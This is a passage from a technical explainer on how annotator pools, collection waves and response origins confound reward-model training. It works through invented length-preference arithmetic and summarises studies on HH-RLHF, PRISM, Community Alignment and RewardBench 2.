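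Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on a version of HH-RLHF in which synthetic labels score every pair on both objectives. They told their reward models which objective to apply. When the objective always matched the type of prompt in training, as in the original data, all three model designs did well on matching pairs. Their accuracy was just below 55% (chance is 50%) on mismatched pairs, such as a harmful request judged for helpfulness. Accuracy on these pairs rose when the training set included some mismatched examples. Specifying the objective was evidently not enough when the type of prompt gave the same information.

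### Two pools that disagree about length

In an invented example, a developer buys 70% of its preference labels from pool A and 30% from pool B. When two answers are equally good, pool A picks the longer one about 77% of the time (log-odds of +1.2), and pool B picks it about 40% of the time (log-odds of −0.4).

Assume for now that the reward model cannot tell which pool a pair came from. It has one weight for length, and the loss is lowest if the predicted probability equals the overall share of pairs that the longer answer won. That share is

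0.7 × 0.769 + 0.3 × 0.401 = 0.658,

and the corresponding log-odds are log(0.658 / 0.342), or about 0.66. Averaging the two pools' log-odds directly would give 0.72, which is slightly wrong because training fits probabilities. The next table repeats the calculation for other purchases.

| Labels from pool A | Labels from pool B | Longer answer wins | Learned log-odds for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
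| 100% | 0% | 77% | +1.20 |
| 70% | 30% | 66% | +0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 58% | +0.34 |
| 30% | 70% | 51% | +0.05 |
| 10% | 90% | 44% | −0.25 |
| 0% | 100% | 40% | −0.40 |

If the preferences within each pool stay the same, the share of labels bought from each pool determines the reward for length. When pool A supplies less than about 27% of the labels, the reward model penalises longer answers. A vendor's price or a delayed delivery could move pool A's share above or below that threshold.

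Policy training can enlarge the difference. Suppose the reference model writes the long and the short answer equally often, and β is 0.1. By the formula for the best policy, the trained model writes the long answer 99.9% of the time if the reward for length is 0.66, and 62% of the time if it is 0.05.

If the model can infer the pool from the prompt, it can learn a length weight of +1.2 for prompts like pool A's and −0.4 for prompts like pool B's. The prompt then changes how much a difference in length is worth, and this effect remains in the comparison, although a bonus that depended only on the prompt would still cancel. If the model assigns 90% probability to a prompt having come from pool A, the same calculation gives a weight of about +1.0.

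Users' messages often reveal which collection they came from. In a test with seven conversation collections, Suh and Chang identified the right one from the users' messages alone 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing, even after removing obvious clues such as privacy placeholders. With three collections, they identified the right one 68.8% of the time from a user's first message. Matching pairs of collections by topic, task, length and similar properties lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 percentage points, so giving every vendor the same mixture of topics would not necessarily hide the source. These clues identify collections of prompts, so a reward model could use them to recognise an annotator pool only if different pools judged different collections. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the language of the prompt is enough to identify the vendor.

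A model that has learned both tastes may be doing what the developer wants, if people who write prompts like pool A's share pool A's taste. It can go wrong when a user's prompt resembles those of a pool whose taste the user doesn't share. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics and prefer detailed, technical answers. Suppose the experts are pool A, the general public is pool B, and a patient copies the name of a rare disease from a hospital letter and asks what it means. The question looks like an expert's, so the reward model scores the longer answer 1.2 higher. If the patient has pool B's taste, the correct difference is −0.4, and the model's choice between two equally good answers will be wrong 60% of the time. An ordinary test set drawn from the same two pools would not reveal this error, because experts labelled its expert-looking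 questions.

### Label noise, distribution shift and length bias

Source confounding can be mistaken for three more familiar problems.

Random label noise reverses some labels regardless of who made them or what the responses are like. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025), for example, uses a single flip probability of 0.1 for HH-RLHF in some of its experiments. A response that would have won 73% of the time then wins about 68%, and its advantage still becomes clear with enough labels. In the length example, by contrast, more labels in the same proportions would only narrow the uncertainty around the model's estimate of +0.66.

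Some bored annotators may always click the response on the left. If the interface randomizes the order of the responses, these clicks only add noise. But if one vendor's interface always shows the newer model's answer on the left, the same clicks consistently favour that model, and the reward model can learn to prefer the newer model's style. The annotators behave the same way in both cases, so checking for this bias requires both the labels and the display order.

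Distribution shift, where the prompts or responses in use differ from those in training, can do damage even with only one source. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots. They generated all the preference labels from a known reward, so the labels had a single source. For an arm that had to reach a target, the learned reward predicted 96.6% of test preferences correctly. But an arm trained to maximise it folded up and spun, succeeding 10% of the time, against 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. Maximising the learned reward had led the arm to behaviour that the comparisons did not cover.

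A reward model trained on 70% pool A data is harder to classify when only 30% of the public it serves shares pool A's taste. Its reward for length is 0.66 when it should be about 0.05. If 70% of the original users shared pool A's taste and the public changed later, this is distribution shift. If the 70% only reflected what the vendors had available, source confounding made the reward wrong from the start. The numbers are the same in both cases, so only a record of why the developer chose the proportions can distinguish them.

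Generic length bias is a tendency to score longer responses higher whatever their source. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 responses with a reward model trained on HH-RLHF and found that scores rose strongly with length. A single annotator pool is enough to produce this bias. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain that people usually prefer detailed answers, which take more words. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits the scores of existing reward models, which made language models trained on the edited scores less wordy.

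A correction for generic length bias can fail if the bias depends on the source. Suppose a developer subtracts the average effect in the length example, +0.66, everywhere. A model that can distinguish the pools would still favour longer answers by 0.54 on prompts like pool A's. On prompts like pool B's, it would penalise them by 1.06, far more than pool B's own annotators did.

The two problems become almost impossible to tell apart if most of the labels come from one pool. With 95% of the labels from pool A, the model learns about +1.10 for length. To a developer who has only the combined data, this looks like a general human preference for long answers, and the few labels from pool B will probably look like noise.

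## When source and quality can be told apart

Pool A favours longer answers and pool B slightly favours shorter ones. Whether a developer can discover this from the labels depends more on which pool judged which prompts than on the number of labels.

### One subject for each pool

Suppose pool A labels only coding questions and pool B only medical ones. When two answers are equally good in other respects, the longer one wins 77% of the coding comparisons (log-odds of +1.2) and 40% of the medical ones (log-odds of −0.4). The pools may have different tastes, or everyone may want longer answers about code and shorter ones about medicine. In the second case, the difference is part of what makes a good answer in each subject.

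Write the log-odds that the longer answer wins as

α + β · M + γ · B,

where M is 1 for medical questions and 0 for coding questions, and B is 1 for labels from pool B and 0 for labels from pool A. Here β is the effect of the subject and γ the effect of the pool. The coding labels give α = 1.2. The medical labels give α + β + γ = −0.4, so β + γ = −1.6. Any two numbers with that sum fit the labels equally well, but they imply different things about the combinations that nobody labelled. The table shows how often the longer answer would win.

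| Explanation | Coding, pool A (labelled) | Medicine, pool B (labelled) | Medicine, pool A (no labels) | Coding, pool B (no labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pools differ | 77% | 40% | 77% | 40% |
| Only the subjects differ | 77% | 40% | 40% | 77% |
| Each accounts for half | 77% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

Here the source and the variable of interest are completely confounded. They always vary together, so no analysis of the data can separate them. A reward model trained on these labels will still learn to score shorter medical answers higher. If the labels differ only because the pools have different tastes, those scores are wrong for every user who shares pool A's taste.

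Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable, because different parameter values produce exactly the same distribution of data. Song, Chan and Wei (2020), in *Flexible experimental designs for valid single-cell RNA-sequencing experiments allowing batch effects correction*, give an example from experiments that measure gene expression in single cells. If one batch contains cell types 1 and 2 and another contains types 3 and 4, no method can separate the effects of batch and cell type. *Batch effects and the effective design of single-cell gene expression studies* describes the same problem in laboratories that use one processing plate for each biological condition. Its own experiment used several plates for each person's cells, so the effects of person and plate could be estimated separately. The person accounted for a median of 8% of the variation in expression and the plate for 4%.

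In HelpSteer3-Preference, differences between English and the other languages can't be separated from differences between vendors. Comparisons between its general, scientific and coding prompts don't have this problem, because one vendor handled all three.

### What partial overlap costs

Overlap means that each source has labelled some items of every relevant kind. In the example, pool A would also label some medical questions and pool B some coding questions.

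Suppose the pools are equally large and each does 90% of its work in its own subject and 10% in the other. Medical labels from pool B then make up 45% of the data, compared with 25% if subject and pool were unrelated. The difference, 0.20, is the covariance of M and B. Each has a variance of 0.25, so their correlation is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8.

When two predictors have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated effect is 1 / (1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At r = 0.8 this is 1 / 0.36, or about 2.8. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 1.7 times as large. The formula is exact for ordinary linear regression and a reasonable approximation here, as long as the comparisons aren't too one-sided.

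| Work in own subject / other subject | Correlation of subject and pool | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.98 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 100% / 0% | 1 | No estimate possible | No estimate possible |

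A general result in causal inference gives the same factor of about 2.8. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) discusses a lower limit on the variance of an estimated effect. If the outcomes are equally variable in both groups and the effect is the same for everyone, the limit is proportional to 1/e + 1/(1 − e), where e is the probability that an item belongs to one of the groups. This sum is 4 for an even split and 11.1 for a 90/10 split.

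If the longer answer wins about half of 2,000 comparisons, the standard error of β is about 0.09 when the work is split evenly and 0.15 when it is split 90/10. A difference of 1.6 would be easy to detect with either split. A difference of 0.2 would be 2.2 standard errors from zero with the even split but only 1.3 with the 90/10 split, too few to distinguish it from chance.

Buying more labels helps little unless some of them are crossed, meaning that a pool gave them outside its own subject. The 90/10 design has 200 crossed labels. If the developer buys another 18,000 labels, all within the pools' own subjects, the total rises tenfold but the standard error falls only from 0.149 to 0.142. If the new labels keep the 90/10 split, the standard error falls to 0.047.

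These calculations assume that the difference between the pools is the same in both subjects. If so, labels for three of the four combinations are enough to predict the fourth. Song and colleagues proved a similar result for their statistical model of gene expression. Under mild conditions, batches don't all have to contain every cell type, as long as chains of batches connect the whole experiment and neighbouring batches share at least two cell types. The proof relies on the differences between cell types being the same in every batch.

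By analogy with the work on cells, several annotator pools could be compared through a chain of shared subjects, even if no subject went to all of them. This is an inference, and it assumes that the pools differ in the same way on every subject. That assumption is less secure for tastes than for cells. If one pool consists of doctors who want brevity only in medical answers, the difference between the pools changes with the subject, and each combination of pool and subject needs its own labels.

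### Labels that annotators would have given

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe preference learning in terms of potential outcomes, a standard way of defining causal effects. An annotator's potential label L(x, y, y') is 1 if they would prefer response y to response y' for prompt x, and 0 otherwise. Each annotator has a potential label for every possible comparison, but the dataset records only the labels for comparisons they made. The aim is to learn the average potential label, which is the share of the whole population that would prefer y if everyone judged the same pair, but the dataset gives only the share among the people who judged it.

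The two shares are equal under three assumptions. One is consistency, which means that the recorded label is the potential label for the comparison shown. This fails if, for example, an interface displays a shortened response while the dataset stores the full text, because the annotator then judged a different comparison from the one in the dataset.

Unconfoundedness means that the comparisons people see are unrelated to how they would judge them. A developer can ensure this by assigning comparisons to annotators at random. The assumption fails if people choose their own topics and their interest in a topic also affects how they judge responses. The same problem arises when developers train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats topic, style and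 user objectives as confounders in this kind of training.

Positivity, also called overlap, means that every comparison of interest has some chance of appearing in the data. Without it, some comparisons may have no judgments, so the share of people who preferred one response over the other is undefined for them.

When all three hold,

P(L(x, y, y') = 1) = P(L = 1 | x, y, y'),

where L on the right is the recorded label. Unconfoundedness makes the people who saw the comparison representative of everyone, and consistency lets their recorded labels stand for their potential ones.

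Kobalczyk and van der Schaar are concerned with characteristics of individual users, but the same reasoning applies to annotator pools. If comparisons are unrelated to taste within each source s, a developer can estimate the population's preference as

Σ_s P(s) · P(L = 1 | x, y, y', s),

where P(s) is the share of the population that source s represents. The formula needs a value for every source. If pool A has never judged anything like the comparison in question, its term is missing, and the developer can fill the gap only with an assumption.

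### When annotators write their own prompts

In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example of medical experts, expertise becomes a confounder when the same people write the prompts and judge the answers, because it then influences both the question and the preference.

Suppose half the population are experts with pool A's taste for length and half are lay people with pool B's. Experts write 90% of the technical questions. Among the people who judge answers to those questions, the longer of two equally good answers wins

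0.9 × 0.769 + 0.1 × 0.401 = 0.732,

or 73% of the time. If everyone judged the same answers, it would win 58% of the time. The formula for average potential labels calls for 58%, but a reward model that sees only the questions and answers will learn 73%.

Recording which judges are experts lets a developer separate expert from lay preferences and weight them correctly, provided both groups judge the same kinds of question. If experts wrote all the technical questions, the record would not help, because the dataset would contain no lay judgements of technical answers. Assigning some expert questions to lay judges would supply those judgements, although a lay person may prefer a simple answer because it is easier to follow or because its errors are harder to spot.

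More detailed records make it possible to adjust for more characteristics, but doing so usually makes unconfoundedness more plausible and overlap less plausible, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains. For example, two pools are more likely to have both judged medical questions than to have both judged long questions in formal English about rare diseases.

### Overlap in features instead of exact texts

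Taken literally, positivity is impossible for text, because a reward model constantly has to score responses that were not in its training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore introduce a weaker condition, latent positivity. They assume that preferences depend on a text through a smaller set of underlying features, such as accuracy and level of detail. The data then need to cover the relevant combinations of these features, but the texts being scored can be new.

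A reward model can learn how much detail and accuracy each affect people's preferences if the training data include both accurate and wrong answers among the detailed ones and among the brief ones. It can then use those features to score a new answer. But if every detailed answer in training is also accurate, the model cannot separate their effects, however many different texts the dataset contains.

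In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) address a related difficulty in estimating how an email's politeness affects the time people take to reply. Adjusting for the full text leaves no overlap between polite and rude emails, because the text determines whether an email is polite. Gui and Veitch train a model to keep the information in the text that helps predict reply time and discard what reveals only politeness. Polite and rude emails can then overlap on what remains, such as their topic.

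The same distinction could matter for preference data, though this application is a proposal. If the technical level of a question changes how much detail people want, the sources need to overlap in technical level. They need not overlap in punctuation habits that reveal a prompt's source but don't affect which response people prefer.

Sources can overlap very little in their full text. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if every item has at least a probability η of coming from each of two groups, no classifier can identify the group correctly more than 1 − η of the time. The same argument gives a limit of 1 − 2η for three groups. Suh and Chang reached 94.2% accuracy with three collections, so η can be at most 2.9%, which means at least some conversations had almost no chance of coming from one of the collections. Without the assistant's replies, their accuracy was 72.5%, which limits η to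 about 14%. These limits apply to overlap in everything in the text, including clues that may have no bearing on preferences.

### Correlated features in UltraFeedback

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when features that a reward model should separate tend to occur together. They built four training sets from UltraFeedback, each with a different correlation between features, then tested the trained models on data with the same correlation as their training set and on data with a correlation of −0.8.

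At a training correlation of 0.6, accuracy fell 8.1 percentage points, from 67.8% on data with the same correlation to 59.7% on data with the correlation reversed. An ordinary test set, drawn the same way as the training data, would have given only the higher figure.

A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to the 80/20 split in the table above, so the training data still contained examples in which the features conflicted. This suggests that reward models can generalise badly even when confounding is well short of complete. But the size of the fall is hard to interpret, because pairs in which two desirable features conflict may be harder to predict even for a model that has learned both correctly. The experiment also varied features of the data rather than annotator pools, so it is only indirect evidence about sources.

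### Two objectives in HH-RLHF

The way Anthropic collected HH-RLHF created a similar problem in real data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that crowdworkers talked to language models and chose between two replies at each turn. They chose the more helpful reply for the helpfulness subset and the more harmful one for the harmlessness subset, where the dataset records the chosen reply as the rejected one.

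Each conversation continued from the chosen reply, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve, while harmlessness conversations tended to get worse. The team believed this made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. This pattern also means that earlier replies, as well as the user's messages, can reveal which objective the annotator applied.

The objective was tied to the collection wave and the response-generating model too:

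| Part of the dataset | How the responses were produced | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An initial model, before training on these preferences | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The replies that a preference model scored highest among several samples | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained on human feedback, updated about once a week | 22,000 | None |

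Harmlessness comparisons make up about half of the base data, 4% of the rejection-sampling data and none of the online data. An analyst studying how judgements of harmlessness differed between early and late models could compare the base data only with the 2,000 harmlessness comparisons in the rejection-sampling data.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) reports that reward models trained on the original labels of both subsets could identify the type of prompt, and scored responses to harmful prompts by harmlessness and responses to harmless prompts by helpfulness. To break this link between prompt type and objective, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the pairs for the opposite objective. A request for a recipe might then have a harmlessness label, and a request for help with a crime might have a helpfulness label.

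This created overlap, but the reward model still had no information about which objective each label reflected. The team tested it on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, each pair containing one safe and one harmful response. The model trained on both objectives scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on helpfulness labels and 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness labels. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with an accuracy of 49.5%, compared with 68.2% for the combined model. The combined model's single score was a compromise between the two objectives, as it was between the two pools' length preferences.

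Even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the best compromise if nobody records the source. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of an assistant that can mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The information greatly benefits a low-income minority and slightly inconveniences a high-income majority. Comparisons record which response each person prefers but not how much the choice matters to them, so a reward model can learn to favor responses that leave the grants out. The paper proves that no deterministic method can always rank alternatives by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited labels for every pair.

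### Changing the overlap between prompt and objective

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave their reward models the objective as an input and used the two sets of labels to vary ρ, the share of training examples in which the objective matched the type of prompt. The two always match at ρ = 1.0, as in the original data, while at ρ = 0.5 the type of prompt gives no information about the objective. If both types of prompt are equally common, the correlation between type and objective is 2ρ − 1, so ρ = 0.9 corresponds to the 90/10 split, which has a correlation of 0.8.

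They compared three designs:

- The Base model receives the objective as an additional input.
- The Multihead model computes one shared set of features and has a separate output for each objective.
- The Adversarial model adds a classifier that tries to identify the objective from the shared features, while training pushes those features to make the classifier fail.

When training included some mismatched examples, the choice of architecture further improved accuracy on them. But at ρ = 1.0, where the type of prompt always matches the objective in training, the Adversarial design stayed below 55%, like the other two. In that case, removing information about the objective from the features also removes information about the type of prompt, which the model may need to judge the response.

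The result is harder to interpret because people labelled the matched examples and GPT-3.5 labelled the mismatched ones, so a change in matching is also a change of annotator. At ρ = 1.0, a reward model learns only from human labels but has to predict GPT-3.5's choices on the mismatched test. Some of its errors may come from differences between human and machine judgement, and the improvement at lower values of ρ may come partly from learning GPT-3.5's preferences. If GPT-3.5 also labelled the matched examples, the effect of matching could be separated from the effect of changing annotators.

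This effect could be large. When GPT-3.5 applied the same objective as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. If the same rate held for mismatched examples, a model that reproduced every human label exactly would score only about 63% against GPT-3.5. A model that averaged out individual annotators' mistakes could do better. A score just below 55% is still poor, but it may be fairer to compare it with a ceiling nearer 63% than 100%. Anthropic's researchers also agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

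The experiment was also easier than most real cases because the model was given the exact objective. A developer who buys labels may know only the vendor's name, and one vendor's annotators can interpret the same instructions differently. Recording the vendor would then leave some confounding in place.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for reliable generalisation. A reward model can predict preferences correctly without overlap if it extrapolates correctly from its training data. D'Amour and colleagues also note that analysts need less overlap if they assume more about the outcome. In the example with one subject for each pool, assuming that β is zero would determine γ as −1.6. That assumption might be correct, but a developer would need evidence from outside the dataset to support it.

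## Evidence that reward models learn the source

A reward model can learn a source only if the prompt or the responses reveal it and training leads the model to use that information. The text usually does reveal the source. Whether reward models use this information is a newer question, and researchers have tested it for only a few kinds of source.

### Reading the source from a conversation

Suh and Chang could recognise the source of a conversation with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses only weighted sums of a language model's features. They sampled 50,000 English conversations from each of seven collections and passed only the users' messages through the language model Qwen2.5-7B, leaving its weights unchanged. They then fitted the probe to the model's features.

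Like a linear probe, a reward model's final layer computes a weighted sum of features, so a reward model could learn to use whatever a linear probe can detect. But a bonus for messages from one source cancels when two responses to the same message are compared, so the source can affect the comparison only by changing how much some property of the responses affects the reward.

The probe's overall accuracy was 53.3%, but its accuracy varied widely between collections. It identified 86.0% of conversations from HH-RLHF, but only 25.7% of those from the larger of two WildChat releases, which it often confused with the smaller one. The next table shows its accuracy when it had to choose between two collections.

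| Pair of collections | Main known difference | Accuracy from users' messages (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M / WildChat-4.8M | Expanded release with newer assistant models | 62.8% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M / Arena | Votes from 2025 against earlier chats, largely from the same site | 77.4% |
| ShareChat / ShareGPT | Two ways of gathering chats that users had shared | 86.8% |
| Arena / HH-RLHF | Volunteers against paid crowdworkers | 96.5% |
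| ShareGPT / HH-RLHF | Shared chats against paid crowdworkers | 97.1% |

The first two rows come closest to comparing collection waves. Even when one service or site supplied both collections, users' messages held some information about which release a conversation belonged to.

Length explains little of this accuracy. In the test with three collections, the full text of users' messages gave 72.5% accuracy, while the number of turns and words alone gave 38.8%, little better than guessing. Converting everything to lower case lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The probe reached 65.3% after training on only 1,200 conversations.

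Topics do not explain most of it either, since matching collections by topic and task made little difference. Suh and Chang also ran that comparison in reverse, selecting conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT so that the classifier's scores matched. Before matching, 13.05% of conversations would have had to change category for the two collections to contain the same mixture of user tasks. After matching, the figure was 1.57%, close to the 1.27% expected between random halves of one collection. The classifier's scores therefore reflected most of the difference in tasks, along with other differences that the categories missed.

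Reward models read responses as well as prompts, and in the three-way test the responses made the source much easier to identify. The origin of a response is therefore probably easier to detect than the origin of a prompt.

In a further experiment, Suh and Chang tested whether models learn these clues in training. They fine-tuned a separate language model on each collection to play the user's side of a conversation, then gave pairs of these simulated users the same goals and the same assistant. A classifier trained only on real conversations correctly identified a simulated user's training collection 59.3% to 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The choice of collection also affected the assistant's performance. One assistant solved 9.6% of a set of maths problems with the simulated user trained on WildChat-1M and 26.8% with the one trained on ShareChat.

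This is still indirect evidence about reward models, because a simulated user learns to imitate the wording of its source, while a reward model learns to predict choices and can ignore wording that doesn't help it do so. The experiments also don't show why the collections differ, because recruitment, payment and time period all changed together.

### Measuring what a reward model memorizes

A study from July 2026 examined reward models themselves. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a reward model's prediction for a preference pair depends on having seen that pair in training. For each pair they calculated

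counterfactual memorization = P(correct | pair in training) − P(correct | pair held out),

where P(correct) is the average probability that the reward models assign to the choice the person actually made. If this is 90% when the pair is in the training data and 40% when it isn't, counterfactual memorization is 0.5. The model has not learned a rule that would predict the choice, so it has to memorize the answer. A value near zero can mean that the model predicts the pair well either way or badly either way, so the team analysed the two probabilities separately as well.

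To estimate them, the team trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from the other five. They held out all of a user's pairs together so that a reward model could not learn someone's taste from one conversation and apply it to another.

They used PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, both of which contain detailed information about users. In both datasets, the people who wrote the prompts also judged the responses.

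| | PRISM | Community Alignment (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 1,400 | About 770 |
| Preference pairs | 57,900 | 137,000 |
| Response origin | 21 models | One model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
| How users judged | Scored each response from 1 to 100 | Chose the best of four |
| Reward models' accuracy | 63% | 69% |

In PRISM, several models competed in the first turn of a conversation, and the winner wrote all the responses in later turns. Reward models could therefore learn about a response's source from the first turns. They could not do this in Community Alignment, where one model wrote every response.

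The team described each pair by 84 properties of the responses, such as length, politeness and refusal, together with the information about users and models. They trained a small neural network to predict each pair's two probabilities and its memorization from these inputs. The network explained 56%, 52% and 39% of the variation in these three quantities, respectively, in PRISM, and 63%, 38% and 33% in Community Alignment. The team then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each group of properties contributed. The table gives the average size of these contributions, which can be compared across rows but are not percentages.

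| Group of properties | PRISM: seen / unseen / memorization | Community Alignment: seen / unseen / memorization |
|---|---|---|
| Response origin | 0.47 / 0.44 / 0.45 | Does not vary |
| Strength of the user's preference | 0.35 / 0.11 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.38 / 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 / 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.20 / 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 / 0.25 / 0.13 | 0.03 / 0.07 / 0.04 |
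| User characteristics | 0.06 / 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.28 / 0.50 / 0.19 |

### Response origin in PRISM

In PRISM, response origin contributed more than any other group, for pairs both inside and outside the training data. The reward models never received the names of the models that wrote the responses, so they must have relied on differences in the text.

The reward models strongly favoured some of the 21 models, mostly the same ones that people favoured. When a response from a favoured model lost, or one from an unpopular model won, the reward models did moderately worse if the pair was in their training data and much worse if it wasn't. This is the pattern to expect from a reward model that learns which models usually win and then memorizes the exceptions.

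Verhoeven and colleagues also ranked the 21 models by their average score, once using only responses that won and once using only responses that lost. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 when people gave the scores and 0.80 when the reward models did, so the reward models were more consistent than people about which models were good. Part of the difference may be that a reward model averages over many people and so gives less erratic scores.

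Favouring a model's style isn't always a mistake, because some of the 21 models did write better answers. Comparisons that a usually strong model loses are more telling, but they have another possible explanation. The model's answer may have been poor, or the user may have had an unusual taste or clicked carelessly. Even an ideal reward model would predict such choices less accurately.

The ranking of causes also depends on the measure. When the team tested how well each group predicted memorization on its own, response origin explained 2% of the variation and the strength of the user's preference explained 21%. Length and complexity explained about 1%, despite their sizeable contributions in the table, so this measure may miss effects that depend on combinations of properties. The results support calling response origin a leading influence in PRISM, but they don't give the size of its effect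 in a form that a developer could use.

### A recruitment wave in Community Alignment

User characteristics mattered little in PRISM but a good deal in Community Alignment. Most of their effect came from people with at most a secondary education. The reward models predicted these users' choices much worse when the training data didn't include them.

Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and other users in English proficiency or topics. They did find a difference in recruitment, as the group came almost entirely from a second wave, which the dataset's creators had organised to include more people with less education. The table shows each combination's share of all users.

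| Education | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| At most secondary school | 2% | 13% |
| Some post-secondary | 6% | 1% |
| Post-secondary graduate | 42% | None |
| Some or all of a graduate degree | 37% | None |

If something about the second recruitment wave changed the labels, this is literally a batch effect. The team lists the wave among the data-collection artefacts that their reward models memorized. But wave and education nearly coincide in this dataset, as year and ancestry did in the 2007 comparison of ethnic groups. The rounded shares imply a correlation of about 0.9 between wave and education, as in a 95/5 split of work between two annotator pools. Separating the two would depend on about 15 less-educated people in the first wave and about eight better-educated people in the second. Education may have influenced what these users preferred, even if it didn't change their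 topics.

It is also uncertain whether the reward models identified users from the second wave. Each training subset left out only a fifth of the users, so it contained most people from that wave. A reward model that could identify their prompts and had learned their preferences should have predicted the held-out members' choices fairly well. The poor predictions would make more sense if the models applied the majority's preferences to everyone and memorized the second wave's choices individually. Careless labels would produce the same result, since no rule can predict them. The team's own interpretation is that the models inferred which wave users belonged to from their prompts and preferences.

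### Limits of the memorization study

The analysis finds only associations. To show that a reward model uses response origin, researchers would have to change the origin while keeping response quality the same, or intervene on the model's internal features. The estimates for unseen pairs are also noisy because each pair was missing from only five of the 25 subsets.

Verhoeven and colleagues built small reward models from Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and trained only a small set of added weights. They repeated a reduced version of the experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model, with fewer training runs. The results correlated strongly with the original ones, and response origin and strength of preference remained among the best predictors of memorization in PRISM. They say this check cannot support conclusions about models with more than 10 billion parameters.

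Two choices in training could have biased the results in opposite directions. The team trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy was highest after one, and the extra passes probably increased memorization. The team also adjusted only a few of the model's weights, which usually leads to less memorization than adjusting all of them.

### A preference for familiar models

A reward model can favour one model's writing for reasons unrelated to the preference data. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour responses from the language model they were built on. The team trained reward models from three families (Tulu, Llama and Qwen) and had them score responses from eight models to 977 prompts. Because reward models score on different scales, the team converted the scores for each prompt into ranks.

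They then compared how different reward models ranked the same responses. If Llama's responses are better, for example, every reward model should rank them higher, so quality can't explain why some reward models rank them higher than other reward models do. Reward models from each family ranked their own family's responses higher than the other reward models did, by a small but statistically significant margin.

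The training data also affected which responses reward models favoured. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two mixtures, one made for Tulu with 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork collection of 80,000 pairs from existing datasets. Those trained on the Tulu mixture favoured Tulu's responses more. That mixture contains responses from a Tulu model, so familiarity with them is a plausible explanation, but the mixtures also differ in size, prompts and judges, any of which could contribute. The preference for the starting model remained when the team compared reward models trained on the same mixture.

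A reward model that favours one model's style may have started with that preference, so a developer cannot assume that the annotators or the preference pairs caused it.

The training mixture also changed what the reward models were good at. Among reward models built from the same Tulu model, the best one trained on the Tulu mixture scored 74.3% on factual accuracy and 71.3% on recognising answers that stay on topic. The best one trained on Skywork scored 62.9% and 93.7%. Combining the mixtures gave 73.3% and 88.9%, close to the better result in each case. The two mixtures seem to have taught different skills, and there is no sign that this source effect was harmful.

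Benchmark scores did not always predict how well a reward model would perform with another source's prompts. When the team used reward models to train a Tulu language model on Tulu prompts, two reward models trained only on Skywork raised the language model's average score on other tasks from 54.1 to 57.0 and 58.5. Several trained only on the Tulu mixture raised it to about 60, despite scoring lower on the benchmark. The team attributes the difference to the mismatch in prompts.

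### Correlations with a model's style

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for a preference for particular writing styles in five public reward models. To measure how typical a response y to prompt x is of model m, they calculated s_m(y | x), the logarithm of the probability that m assigns to the response, divided by the response's length in bytes. A bland, predictable response scores highly for every model, so they subtracted the median for the other models they tested:

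Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over the other models p.

A positive Δs_m means that the response is more typical of m than of the other models. They calculated Δs_m for ten language models and 4,800 responses to 2,400 prompts, then calculated its rank correlation with each reward model's scores.

| Reward model | Correlation with the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correlation with the style of its own base model | Average size across ten models |
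|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
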